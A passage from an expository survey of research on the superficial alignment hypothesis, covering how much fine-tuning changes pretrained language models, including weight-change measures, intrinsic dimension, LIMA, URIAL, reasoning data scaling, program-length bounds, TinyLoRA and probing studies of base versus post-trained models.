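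Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models with about 1 billion parameters at different learning rates. At the same training loss, higher rates turned the models' internal representations further from those of the base model and lowered their scores on general benchmarks more. The learning rate can therefore affect how far the representations move, even when the model fits the training data equally well.

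Theoretical work on simple networks also finds that fine-tuning can either reuse pretrained features or learn new ones. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026), the initial weights determine which happens. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that fine-tuning can learn a feature that training from random weights would miss. The linear account cannot describe this because it keeps features fixed. It is most plausible for gentle fine-tuning on tasks close to pretraining, and nobody has shown that it covers the full post-training of an assistant.

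### Intrinsic dimension

Another approach asks how many adjustable numbers fine-tuning needs. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, froze the pretrained weights θ₀ and trained only a short list z of d numbers, which a fixed random map P spreads over all the weights:

θ = θ₀ + P z

Training starts at z = 0, which gives the pretrained model. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest d at which training z reaches 90% of the score obtained by training every weight. For RoBERTa-Large with d = 1,000, storing P as an ordinary table of random numbers would take 1.42 terabytes, so the group used a structured random map that needs no stored table. In their best version, they also trained a separate scale for each layer and counted these scales in d.

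The experiments used two tasks, MRPC and QQP, in which the model decides whether two texts mean the same thing. MRPC has about 3,700 training pairs of sentences, and QQP has about 363,000 training pairs of questions.

| Model | Intrinsic dimension on MRPC | Intrinsic dimension on QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

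RoBERTa-Large has about 355 million weights, yet 207 numbers were enough for MRPC. Across more than a dozen pretrained models, larger ones generally needed fewer numbers, although their pretraining also differed. To isolate the effect of pretraining, Aghajanyan and colleagues trained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension on six tasks every 10,000 steps. It fell as pretraining continued and was higher for harder tasks.

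At 32 bits each, the 207 numbers hold about 6,600 bits, more than the MRPC labels, which carry at most 3,700. The QQP result is stronger because its 774 numbers hold about 25,000 bits, while the labels carry up to 363,000. These 774 numbers can't store all the labels, and most of what the model needs to judge new pairs must come from pretraining.

The 90% threshold makes the numbers look smaller because it applies to the total score rather than to the improvement over a simple baseline. If full fine-tuning reaches 85%, the threshold is 76.5%. If always giving the more common answer scores 68%, reaching the threshold takes an improvement of only 8.5 points, half of the 17 points that full fine-tuning gains.

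Malladi and colleagues offer a reason why a random map can work. Random projections with enough dimensions roughly preserve the dot products between gradients. So where the kernel account holds, training a few numbers that are randomly mapped to the weights has much the same effect as training all the weights directly.

The weights may have to move far even when a task can be learned by adjusting few numbers. A gradient projected onto a random d-dimensional slice of a D-dimensional space keeps, on average, only about √(d/D) of its length. For 207 dimensions out of 355 million, that fraction is 0.00076. If the linear approximation held, the weights would have to move about 1,300 times as far within the slice as along the full gradient to change an output by the same amount. Intrinsic dimension, like the program lengths of Vergara-Browne and colleagues, is therefore evidence about information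 rather than distance. It gives only an upper limit on how many numbers a task needs.

### Sensitivity after long pretraining

The effect of moving the weights a given distance also depends on how long pretraining lasted. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) instruction-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints from different points in pretraining. The base model kept improving with more pretraining, but after instruction tuning, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse than the one from 2.3 trillion on a test of following instructions, and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. They did not see this decline in OLMo-7B up to 3 trillion tokens.

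To find the cause, they pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added the same amount of random noise to each model's weights. The longer a model had pretrained, the more the noise worsened its predictions of ordinary web text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern, although a fixed learning rate doesn't guarantee that the weights move equally far. When they chose the best learning rate for each model and task, some of the declines disappeared but others remained.

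A two-layer linear network shows how this can happen. It learns the features of its task one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. If the layers have width m and the noise in each weight has standard deviation γ, learning another feature of strength σ changes the loss after noise by at least

2mγ²σ − σ²

The first term is the increase in loss that arises because the weights carrying the new feature also pass on noise from the other layer. The second is the reduction in loss from learning the feature. Suppose 2mγ² = 2. Learning a feature of strength 3 can lower the noisy loss by up to 3, but learning one of strength 1 raises it by at least 1. Late in pretraining, when only weak features remain to be learned, further learning therefore lowers the loss without noise but raises the noisy loss.

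Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, describe the damage with a formula that applies to any small step Δ:

rise in pretraining loss ≈ ½ ‖Δ‖² κ

The curvature κ measures how sharply the pretraining loss bends upwards along the step. The change in this loss has no first-order term because long pretraining has brought its gradient close to zero, while the new task's gradient is not yet zero. Suppose the new task's loss falls with a slope of 1 along the step and κ is 1. A step of length 0.01 then lowers the new loss by 0.01 and raises the pretraining loss by only 0.00005, so a model can learn something new while forgetting little. This advantage shrinks as the curvature or step length grows.

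Watts and colleagues found that, in models with 60 million parameters, curvature along the fine-tuning direction rose with the number of pretraining tokens. They then pretrained models with a method that favours flatter regions of the loss. Fine-tuning these models on code raised their pretraining loss by 0.1, compared with 0.5 for ordinary models with the same fine-tuning loss. The formula usually overestimated the damage, and it was least accurate after long pretraining and at high fine-tuning rates.

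Rofin and colleagues attribute the growing sensitivity mainly to the fall in the learning rate late in pretraining. In SmolLM3-3B, sensitivity to noise stayed flat while the learning rate was constant. When the rate fell, both sensitivity to noise and the loss of general abilities after fine-tuning rose sharply. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. The falling rate is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero in all their small models and still found greater sensitivity in those trained on more tokens.

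A relative weight change of 0.01 can do more damage in a heavily pretrained model than in a lightly pretrained one. Relative weight change is therefore a poor way to compare how much fine-tuning altered the behaviour of different models, such as a network from 2010 and a current one.

### From a short distance to little learning

To get from "the weights barely moved" to "the outputs barely changed", one needs a limit on how strongly the outputs respond to the weights:

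|f(θ + Δ) − f(θ)| ≤ L ‖Δ‖

where L is the greatest length of the gradient between the two settings. For the unit with 10,000 inputs, L is 100, so a weight change of 0.01 can shift the output by 1. A list of relative weight changes contains no information about L. The KL penalty in preference training, by contrast, limits the change in outputs directly.

A small weight change doesn't show that little was learned. Suppose fine-tuning moved each of 7 billion weights up or down by 1% of its size. The relative weight change would be 0.01 for every possible pattern of ups and downs, yet the pattern could hold one bit per weight, or about 875 megabytes in total. A network may be unable to use that much information.

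It is also not enough for training to be linear with fixed features. A model with 125 million weights has 125 million such features, and if the gradients for 1,000 training examples are linearly independent, a weighted sum of the features can be found to fit any set of labels for those examples, including random ones.

Gröger and colleagues tested whether a small update can store information that the model did not learn in pretraining. In two of their tasks, the answers followed an arbitrary letter cipher or an arbitrary table of words, which no model could have seen before. Training one constant vector per layer, about 43,000 numbers for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, worked as well as training a low-rank adapter. The base model could already use a table, but it had to learn the contents of this one from the new training data.

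Concluding from a small weight change that the model learned little requires assuming that the change mostly selects among abilities the base model already has. That assumption is also the claim of the superficial alignment hypothesis, so it is circular to rely on it when citing a small weight change as evidence for the hypothesis.

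## How little it takes to adapt a pretrained model: examples, prompts and bits

If a base model already has most of an assistant's abilities, a small amount of extra material should be enough to bring them out. Researchers can test this without measuring any weights by giving a pretrained model a few examples, a prompt or a handful of trainable numbers and seeing how well it performs. The result depends heavily on how they define good performance.

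### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues wrote that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining". In their view, alignment only selects a "subdistribution of formats" for the model to use with people. These formats are ways of writing that already appear in the pretraining data, including the helpful answer. They reasoned that if alignment is mostly about style, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to make a good assistant.

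The researchers collected 1,000 prompts with responses, about 750,000 tokens in total. Of these, 400 came from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short stories. The researchers wrote another 200 themselves and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They varied the prompts widely but kept all the responses in the style of a helpful assistant. They then fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model, LLaMA 65B, on these examples alone and called the result LIMA.

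In the spring of 2023, the group gave 300 new prompts to LIMA and five other assistants and asked crowd workers which of two answers they preferred. The workers rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46% and Bard's in 58%. Against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, the figure was 65%.

These assistants had different base models, so the comparisons reflect the quality of both pretraining and alignment. The fifth, Alpaca 65B, is a fairer comparison because the group made it by fine-tuning the same LLaMA model on 52,000 examples. Workers tended to prefer LIMA to Alpaca. In further tests on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, ChatGPT graded answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Filtering the training examples for quality raised the average grade by half a point, but using up to 16 times as many examples did not raise it.

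LIMA could hold a conversation to some extent even though its fine-tuning set contained none. Adding 30 conversations to the set raised the share of excellent replies from 45% to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Thirty examples seem far too few to teach conversation from scratch, so this is some of the best evidence in the study that the ability came from pretraining.

The main limitation is that a preference rating doesn't measure whether an answer is correct, so grades for helpfulness can level off while accuracy is still rising. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school math problems from GSM8K. On the GSM8K test, the LIMA copy got 14.7% of the answers right and the math copy got 46.5%. But GPT-4o, given the judging prompt from the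 LIMA study, preferred the LIMA copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the math copy's 0.24% of the time.

The mathematics copy must have been the only one with the right answer on at least 31.8% of the questions, or about 420 of the 1,319 in the test, but the judge preferred its answer on about three questions. That copy wrote terse chains of sub-questions, so the judge was probably rewarding a chattier style. On questions that require combining two facts, the judge did favour the more accurate model. The judge was GPT-4o rather than a crowd worker, but Zhou and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with their workers 78% of the time, nearly as often as the workers agreed with one another.

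The LIMA experiment therefore supports the part of the hypothesis about style. It provides much less evidence about capabilities, because the group didn't measure any that more fine-tuning might have improved.

### Prompting without training

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by comparing base and post-trained models token by token. The post-trained model first answers a question, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, the researchers give the base model the question and the answer so far, then check how highly it ranks the token the post-trained model chose.

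On 1,000 questions, the token chosen by the chat version of Llama 2 7B was also the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Tokens outside the top three mostly expressed style or caution, such as "Thank", "However", "sorry" and "cannot". For names and facts, the two models mostly chose the same tokens. Two other pairs of models gave similar results. The differences between base and tuned models shrank as an answer went on.

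One reason they shrank is that the base model was given the assistant's own words as context. After an opening such as "Thank you for asking! The", the most likely continuation is a helpful answer. The comparison shows that a base model can continue an assistant's answer, but not that it would have started one itself.

Two answers can also agree on most tokens and still differ in an important way. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" differ in a single word. In a 200-token answer, 77.7% agreement means the base model would have chosen about 45 tokens differently. The method counts a changed greeting and a changed conclusion equally. Measuring how often two unrelated base models agree on the same text would help put the figure in context, since grammar alone makes many tokens easy to predict. *What makes Reasoning Models Different* (2025) suggests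 that reasoning abilities may be less superficial than the earlier findings implied.

Lin and colleagues then tried to get a base model to act as an assistant without further training. They wrote a fixed prompt of 1,011 tokens, called URIAL, which describes the assistant's role and gives three sample questions with answers in a typical assistant's style. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the models' answers to 1,000 prompts from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factuality and safety. The table gives the averages. Lin and colleagues compressed the weights of the 70B models to save memory.

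| Base model | Simple template | URIAL prompt | Developer's post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The style of the sample answers mattered a lot. Llama 2 7B averaged only 3.18 with plainly written examples. The choice of questions mattered little, since Mistral scored 4.63 with the original examples and 4.64 with three different ones. The 70B model reached 4.62 with a single example.

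The prompt changed behaviour greatly without changing any weights. In at least one case, it also did less harm than post-training. When asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, Mistral 7B with the prompt correctly said yes, while the post-trained version said no.

The grades have the same weakness as LIMA's, because they mostly reflect how an answer reads. When Lin and colleagues separated the results by subject, the open models they tested were weak at mathematics and coding, with or without URIAL. They suggest that these tasks, and agents that act on their own, may still need fine-tuning.

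### Reasoning scores that keep rising

Raghavendra and colleagues chose tasks with right answers. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 7,500 mathematics problems, 2,700 questions that require combining facts, 10,000 coding exercises, or one of two sets of general instructions. For each task they trained on increasingly large subsets, starting with 100 examples. The scores followed a power law in the number of examples, D:

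score = a D^(1/b)

For Llama-3-8B on mathematics, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66. The formula gives a score of about 36% for 100 examples, 48% for 1,000 and 62% for 7,500. The next table shows the relative increase in this model's score on each task that would come from using ten times as many examples.

| Task | b | Gain from ten times as many examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7.66 | 35% |
| Combining facts | 7.77 | 34% |
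| Following instructions, trained on demanding prompts | 11.90 | 21% |
| Following instructions, trained on simpler prompts | 21.12 | 12% |
| Coding | 23.43 | 10% |

After a few hundred examples, performance on mathematics and multi-step questions was clearly still far from its ceiling. The evidence from coding is weaker for this model, although Llama 2 7B, which started out worse at coding, would gain 38%. No such law can hold indefinitely, and the one for mathematics would reach 100% at about 280,000 examples.

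To separate style from substance, the group had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts, whereas reasoning errors continued to fall. The total number of mistakes correlated closely with reasoning errors (r² of 0.98 in mathematics and 0.99 on multi-step questions), but also with formatting errors (0.93 and 0.83), so the correlations separate the two causes less clearly than the error counts do.

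These results show that fine-tuning keeps improving reasoning scores well after the model gets the format right. They don't show whether the model learned new ways to reason or became more reliable at using those it had. The group tested every model without worked examples in the prompt, so a base model that could solve a problem only after seeing such examples would count as unable to solve it.

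### Adding facts from after the cut-off

Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning can add knowledge. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3-8B's pretraining data end, and wrote a direct question and a two-step question about each. For example, one direct question was which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and the matching two-step question was who that artist's father is.

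They compared the base model with a copy first trained on older multi-step questions to recall a relevant fact and then reason from it. They then introduced the new events, either by fine-tuning each model on the direct questions or by putting the relevant event in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Stage | Direct: base | Direct: practised | Two-step: base | Two-step: practised |
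|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning the events | 8 | 32 | 12 | 27 |
| After fine-tuning on the events | 65 | 81 | 37 | 55 |
| With the event in the prompt | 49 | 86 | 34 | 71 |

Fine-tuning clearly added facts. The direct scores exaggerate how well, because the models had trained on those questions, but the two-step scores also rose, by 25 points for the base model and 28 for the one that had practised reasoning. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that practice in reasoning helps a model absorb new knowledge. The fine-tuning results don't really support this, because a difference of 3 points on only 100 questions is well within chance. The practised model already had most of its lead before it learned any of the events.

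Practice did help the models use facts given in the prompt. With those facts, the two-step score rose by 44 points for the practised model and 22 for the base model. A base model fine-tuned on LIMA's examples reached 48% on the same test. Learning to answer questions in general therefore accounts for more than a third of the difference between the base model's 34% and the practised model's 71%, and practice in multi-step reasoning accounts for the rest.

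Raghavendra and colleagues tested a strict version of the hypothesis, in which a model learns its knowledge entirely in pretraining. Their experiment refutes that version by showing that a model can learn facts during fine-tuning. It does not refute the original, whose wording is "almost entirely", because a hundred news items are few compared with what a language model knows.

### Lambert's objection

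Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong but grants that it gets some important intuitions right. Lambert argues that a few thousand examples can greatly improve a model's results on tests of chat quality, but that these gains don't always carry over to harder abilities. A base model trained by reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems can learn to write out long chains of reasoning and then score higher on many other reasoning tests. Lambert calls this change in behaviour "far from superficial".

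This position is consistent with the elicitation theory, which Lambert also favours. One can hold that post-training mostly draws out latent abilities without holding that this is easy or only affects style. In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an Interconnects essay, Lambert accepts that the results of Raghavendra and colleagues show post-training can teach new skills, but says the hard part is knowing when a skill is entirely new. Lambert also notes that one model kept improving at mathematics with up to 14.3 million fine-tuning examples, though most of the improvement came early.

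The curve for Llama-3-8B can be read the same way. According to the fitted formula, the first 100 mathematics problems give more than half of the score the model reaches with 7,500. Someone who believes in elicitation will emphasise this early gain, while a critic will emphasise the improvement from the remaining 7,400 problems.

The current version of Lambert's book limits the elicitation theory to lighter post-training, because reinforcement learning accounts for a growing share of the computation used to train leading models. That share was about 5% for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that made the method popular. But the amount of computation doesn't show how much a model learned, because reinforcement learning uses much of it to generate attempts at problems, and each attempt may receive only a single right-or-wrong reward.

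### Turning examples, adapters and prompts into programs

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply to both critics that the hypothesis never specified how good the adapted model had to be. Raghavendra and Lambert took it to mean that a few examples should bring a model to its best possible score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues make the score part of the definition instead. Their measure C(T_δ | θ), introduced earlier, is the length of the shortest program that reaches score δ on task T with access to a model's weights, θ. The counterpart for programs without a model is

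C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

The hypothesis is then that for many useful tasks, C(T_δ) is large but C(T_δ | θ) is small. A program that solved school mathematics problems from scratch would need to interpret English, plan a solution and calculate, but one with access to a language model may only need to load it and supply a suitable prompt.

This definition puts the different kinds of evidence on one scale. Researchers had argued that adaptation is superficial because it needs few examples, because it needs few trainable parameters, or because a prompt is enough. Each of these methods can be written as a program, and the program's length can be measured in bits.

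The group uses the model itself to compress examples and prompts. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability one half takes 1 bit and one with probability 1 in 1,000 takes about 10. A program based on examples decompresses a batch, trains the model on it, then decompresses the next batch. A program based on a prompt decompresses the prompt and places it before each question.

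A program based on an adapter has to store the adapter's numbers, usually at 16 bits each. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, even the smallest ordinary low-rank adapter has 8,192 numbers and takes 131,072 bits. The program's length also includes the script that runs everything, but not the model's weights or the standard programming libraries.

### From half a kilobyte to six gigabytes

Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied these methods to three base models, SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and two sizes of Olmo3 (7 billion and 32 billion). They tested mathematics with GSM8K, translation from English to French, and instruction following with IFEval, which includes instructions such as avoiding commas. Before adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. The table gives some of the programs the researchers found.

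| Base model and test | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B, GSM8K | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B, GSM8K | 1.2 million bits (151 kB) | 78.4% |
| Olmo3-7B, GSM8K | 5 million bits (0.6 MB) | 67.6%, its best |
| Olmo3-7B, IFEval | 25 million bits (3 MB) | 68.5%, its best |
| SmolLM3, GSM8K | 50 billion bits (6.2 GB) | 58.4%, its best |

Most of the shortest programs used prompts. If the 4,358-bit program did, its script took up 3,704 bits, leaving 654 bits (82 bytes) for the compressed prompt. This program raised Olmo3-32B's score by at least 42 points. Raising it another 6 points required a program 275 times as long, and even the longest programs scored hardly any higher.

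These diminishing returns are compatible with the power laws that Raghavendra and colleagues found. The largest mathematics dataset in the new study has 395,000 problems and compresses to about 30 million bits, or 76 bits per problem. At that rate, the 7,500 problems in the earlier study would take about 70 kB. They would probably compress less well, because the larger dataset contains many rewordings of the same problems, but even at ten times that size they would take less than a megabyte. Llama-3-8B's reasoning could therefore improve steadily over thousands of examples and still require very little information beyond what was in the base model.

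The SmolLM3 program takes up 6.2 GB mostly because the group wrote it to store the whole fine-tuned model, whose three billion weights at 16 bits each take up about 6 GB. A program that stored the mathematics dataset and repeated the fine-tuning should produce the same weights and take up only about 4 MB, so the 6.2 GB figure is not strong evidence that adaptation requires a lot of information.

This makes the gigabyte figure a very loose upper bound. The other figures are upper bounds too, but a low upper bound is enough to show that a task takes little information. If nobody finds a short program, one may still exist, so the method can support the hypothesis but can't refute it.

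Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the measurements on post-trained versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo3-7B, whose scores hardly improved with programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kB). They conclude that pretraining makes high scores possible, and post-training makes them reachable with a very short program.

One complication is that the developers had included training data for both GSM8K and IFEval in post-training. A model already trained on a task needs little further information to do it. The group acknowledges this and tested two other tasks, translation and logical inference between sentences, to separate the effects.

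The post-trained models also scored higher than anything the group achieved with the base models. On GSM8K, SmolLM3 went from 58.4% to 82.8%. The study gives no way to bring the base model to 82.8% other than storing the entire post-trained model, which takes 6 GB. Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite a method that compresses the weight changes of other fine-tuned models to about 1 bit per parameter with little loss. If it worked here, it would lower the upper bound on size to about 375 MB. Post-training used 37.5 billion different tokens. So the claim that adaptation takes only kilobytes remains untested on this model for the scores developers reach.

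### What the new definition leaves out

The definition doesn't set a maximum program length or a minimum score for the adaptation to count as superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to choose these values, so they report the whole curve. They also can't estimate C(T_δ), the length of a program that works without a model, so they can't calculate how much of the necessary information the pretrained model supplies. They assume C(T_δ) is large for tasks like school mathematics, which is plausible.

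A bigger change is that the new version no longer mentions formats. Zhou and colleagues claimed that alignment teaches a model how to present what it knows. A short program could do that, but it could also teach the model something new. If each of the 100 news events from the earlier experiment compressed to 100 bits, all 100 would fit in 10,000 bits. A model that learned them would gain new knowledge, but by this measure the adaptation would look as small as a change of tone.

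A short program can also change behaviour greatly, as the one-character edit to the login page did. The bit counts are good evidence that adaptation adds little information, but we can't tell from them whether that information selects a format, teaches a fact or changes what the model will do.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues give up part of the original claim so that they can measure what remains. This is worthwhile because critics and defenders had been arguing about "knowledge" and "capabilities" without agreeing on what counted as either. Their version also exposes a weakness in one earlier test. That test trained only a model's output layer and took a poor score as evidence that the task wasn't superficial, but much shorter programs of other kinds score higher.

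### A thousand examples of reasoning

Since 2025, several groups have tried to do for reasoning what LIMA did for conversation. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) began with 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning and answer for each. They removed badly formatted questions and those that either of two Qwen models could solve. From the rest they chose questions across 50 subjects, favouring those with long reasoning, to reach a final set of 1,000.

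They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set in 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a competition for strong secondary-school students, the number of correct answers rose from 8 to 15. On a set of doctoral-level science questions, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 56.6%. To make the model reason for longer, they blocked the stop marker whenever the model was about to end its reasoning and added the word "Wait". This raised the AIME score to 17.

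Training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial further gain. Choosing 1,000 at random, or by length or variety alone, gave results about 30% worse on AIME. Only 53.6% of the solutions in the chosen set were correct, which suggests that the model learned how to work through a problem more than it learned particular answers.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes this result to show that the ability to reason is latent in pretrained weights. The experiment can't show that, because it started from an instruct model that Qwen's developers had already post-trained. Before the experiment, the model solved 84.0% of a standard set of competition problems. The 1,000 examples may have drawn out abilities that came from pretraining, post-training or both.

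Counting examples is also misleading here, because a chain of reasoning can run to thousands of tokens, whereas LIMA's examples averaged about 750. More data did help another model of the same size, which solved about 22 of the AIME problems after DeepSeek's developers fine-tuned it on 800,000 examples. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether 1,000 examples could achieve that.

Ye and colleagues made a similar argument in *LIMO*, also in 2025. Later researchers cite the paper as finding that about a thousand examples are enough for supervised fine-tuning on reasoning.

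### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the number of trained parameters instead of the number of examples. An ordinary low-rank adapter for a model with 8 billion parameters has at least 3 million numbers. Theirs, called TinyLoRA, can have as few as one:

W′ = W + U Σ (a₁P₁ + a₂P₂ + …) Vᵀ

U, Σ and V contain the two components of the pretrained matrix W with the largest singular values. Each P is a small, fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers a₁, a₂ and so on, which many matrices in the model can share. The adapter can therefore only remix patterns to which W already responds strongly.

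Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91% by training only 13 parameters (26 bytes), and to 95% by training 120. Supervised fine-tuning with the same numbers of parameters reached only 83% and 84%.

Elsewhere in the paper, in results taken from another study, the same model before training scores 88.2% on GSM8K, 12 points above the starting score used here. If the difference comes from the test set-up, much of the 15-point gain may come from learning to give answers in the form the test expects. Harder tests leave more room for improvement. The table gives results for the same model after training on difficult mathematics problems. The first and last rows come from the other study, so the comparison is approximate.

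| Trained numbers | Average over six mathematics tests | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 3.3% |
| 13 | 50.1% | 16.0% |
| 196 | 53.2% | 16.7% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2% | 20.0% |

Training thirteen numbers gave about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 gave 87%. The thirteen numbers take up 26 bytes, which is too little to hold the contents of a mathematics course. Even a complete program for adapting the model would be short, since the fixed matrices come from the model's own weights and a random number generator. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the necessary knowledge and only needs to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers.

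They explain the advantage of reinforcement learning with an argument similar to Hinton's about labels. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most 1 bit. In the GSM8K runs, the model made 4 attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of 3 passes, so it received 90,000 rewards, or at most about 11 kB of information about what worked. In supervised fine-tuning, the model has to predict every token of a written solution, including wording unrelated to the mathematics, and a tiny adapter can't store all of that.

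A small amount of information can take a lot of effort to find. In these figures, finding 26 useful bytes took 90,000 attempts. Similarly, a six-digit code contains only about 20 bits, but someone who doesn't know it may need a million tries.

These experiments also started from instruct models, so they measure how little it takes to adapt a model that has already been post-trained. They agree with Vergara-Browne and colleagues, who found that programs of about a kilobyte were enough for such models. Qwen2.5-Math, a version of Qwen with extra pretraining on mathematics, needed more trained numbers. It achieved 29% of the gain from full fine-tuning with 196 of them and 70% with 392.

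Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same score, and they barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues think Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. If so, 13 numbers were enough partly because Qwen had already been trained on this kind of mathematics, and a subject less common in its pretraining data would need a larger update, though the group tested only mathematics.

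## Comparing the internals of base and post-trained models

When a short program makes a base model much better at mathematics, the model may already have been computing the necessary information without using it, or it may have lacked that computation. To tell these cases apart, researchers distinguish the information in a model's internal states (its representations) from the way the model turns that information into an answer (its readout). A change in the readout alone would support the superficial alignment hypothesis more directly than a small change in the weights does.

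### Probes, stitching and patching

At each layer, a language model computes an internal state, a list of numbers, for every token of the prompt. The state at one token can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones, and the model predicts the next token from the state at the last position. If a prompt contains a text followed by a question, information from the text can reach the answer only through the positions after the text.

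A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these states. They record the states for many texts with known labels, find the weighted sum of the numbers in each state that best separates the labels, and test it on new texts. If the probe predicts the new labels well, the states contain the information, but the model may not use it.

Model stitching combines the first layers of one checkpoint with the remaining layers of another. The layers usually work together because both checkpoints started from the same pretrained weights. If a base model behaves like the post-trained model when its first eight layers are replaced with the post-trained model's, the weights in those layers are enough to produce the change in behavior.

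Activation patching compares two models without changing their weights. The researcher runs one model on a prompt, copies its activations at chosen positions in one layer, and inserts them into the other model while it processes the same prompt. If the second model then answers like the first, the copied activations contained the difference between the two models.

### Judging who wrote a text

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) applied these methods to six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The models were asked to judge whether a human or an AI had written each German text. The texts were 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. Laubrock scored each text by how much more probability the model gave to the answer "AI" than to "human". The chosen word alone would have revealed little, because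 in 23 of 36 conditions the model preferred the same answer for more than 95% of the texts.

The measure of success, d′, comes from the psychology of perception:

d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a randomly chosen human text, and z converts that probability into standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 means that the model does no better than chance. At a d′ of 1, it gives the AI text the higher score in 76% of such pairs, and at 2, in 92%. A negative d′ means that human texts tend to get higher "AI" scores than AI texts. A general bias towards "human" doesn't affect d′, because it shifts every score equally.

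Probes two thirds of the way up the networks reached a median d′ of 1.35 on the chats, 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the summaries. The models' own answers were mostly near chance and often below it. On the newspaper segments, post-trained Qwen3 8B had a d′ of −1.01, which means it ordered only 24% of pairs correctly.

Post-training made the answers worse in 14 of 18 comparisons. The average change in d′ across the model families was −0.34 (95% confidence interval −0.56 to −0.11). For a model that started at chance, a change of that size would reduce the share of correctly ordered pairs from 50% to about 41%. The average was similar over three wordings of the prompt (−0.29), but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decline with all three.

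Classifiers that only counted words did as well as the probes or better, so the probes could succeed without the models having a concept of AI authorship. The models also had no single authorship signal to read, since in Gemma and Qwen a probe trained on the newspaper segments ranked the chats in reverse. A model can therefore score below chance by applying cues from one kind of text to another, without misreading a correct judgment of its own.

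### Negated statements

Laubrock's second task avoids that problem because each statement is either true or false. The models judged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated true statements from false ones perfectly in every base model (d′ = 4.54, the highest measurable value), but several of these models answered poorly.

| Model | d′ of base model's answers | d′ of post-trained model's answers |
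|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 |

Post-training corrected the judgment in four models. The two Gemma results are less certain, because the base versions assigned most of their probability to words other than "True" and "False".

Post-training hardly changed most models' answers to a set of affirmative statements about varied facts. The probes were far from perfect on these statements, and the base models' answers were already nearly as accurate. Post-training thus helped models use information they already had but did little when they lacked it, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would suggest.

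### Early weights and late positions

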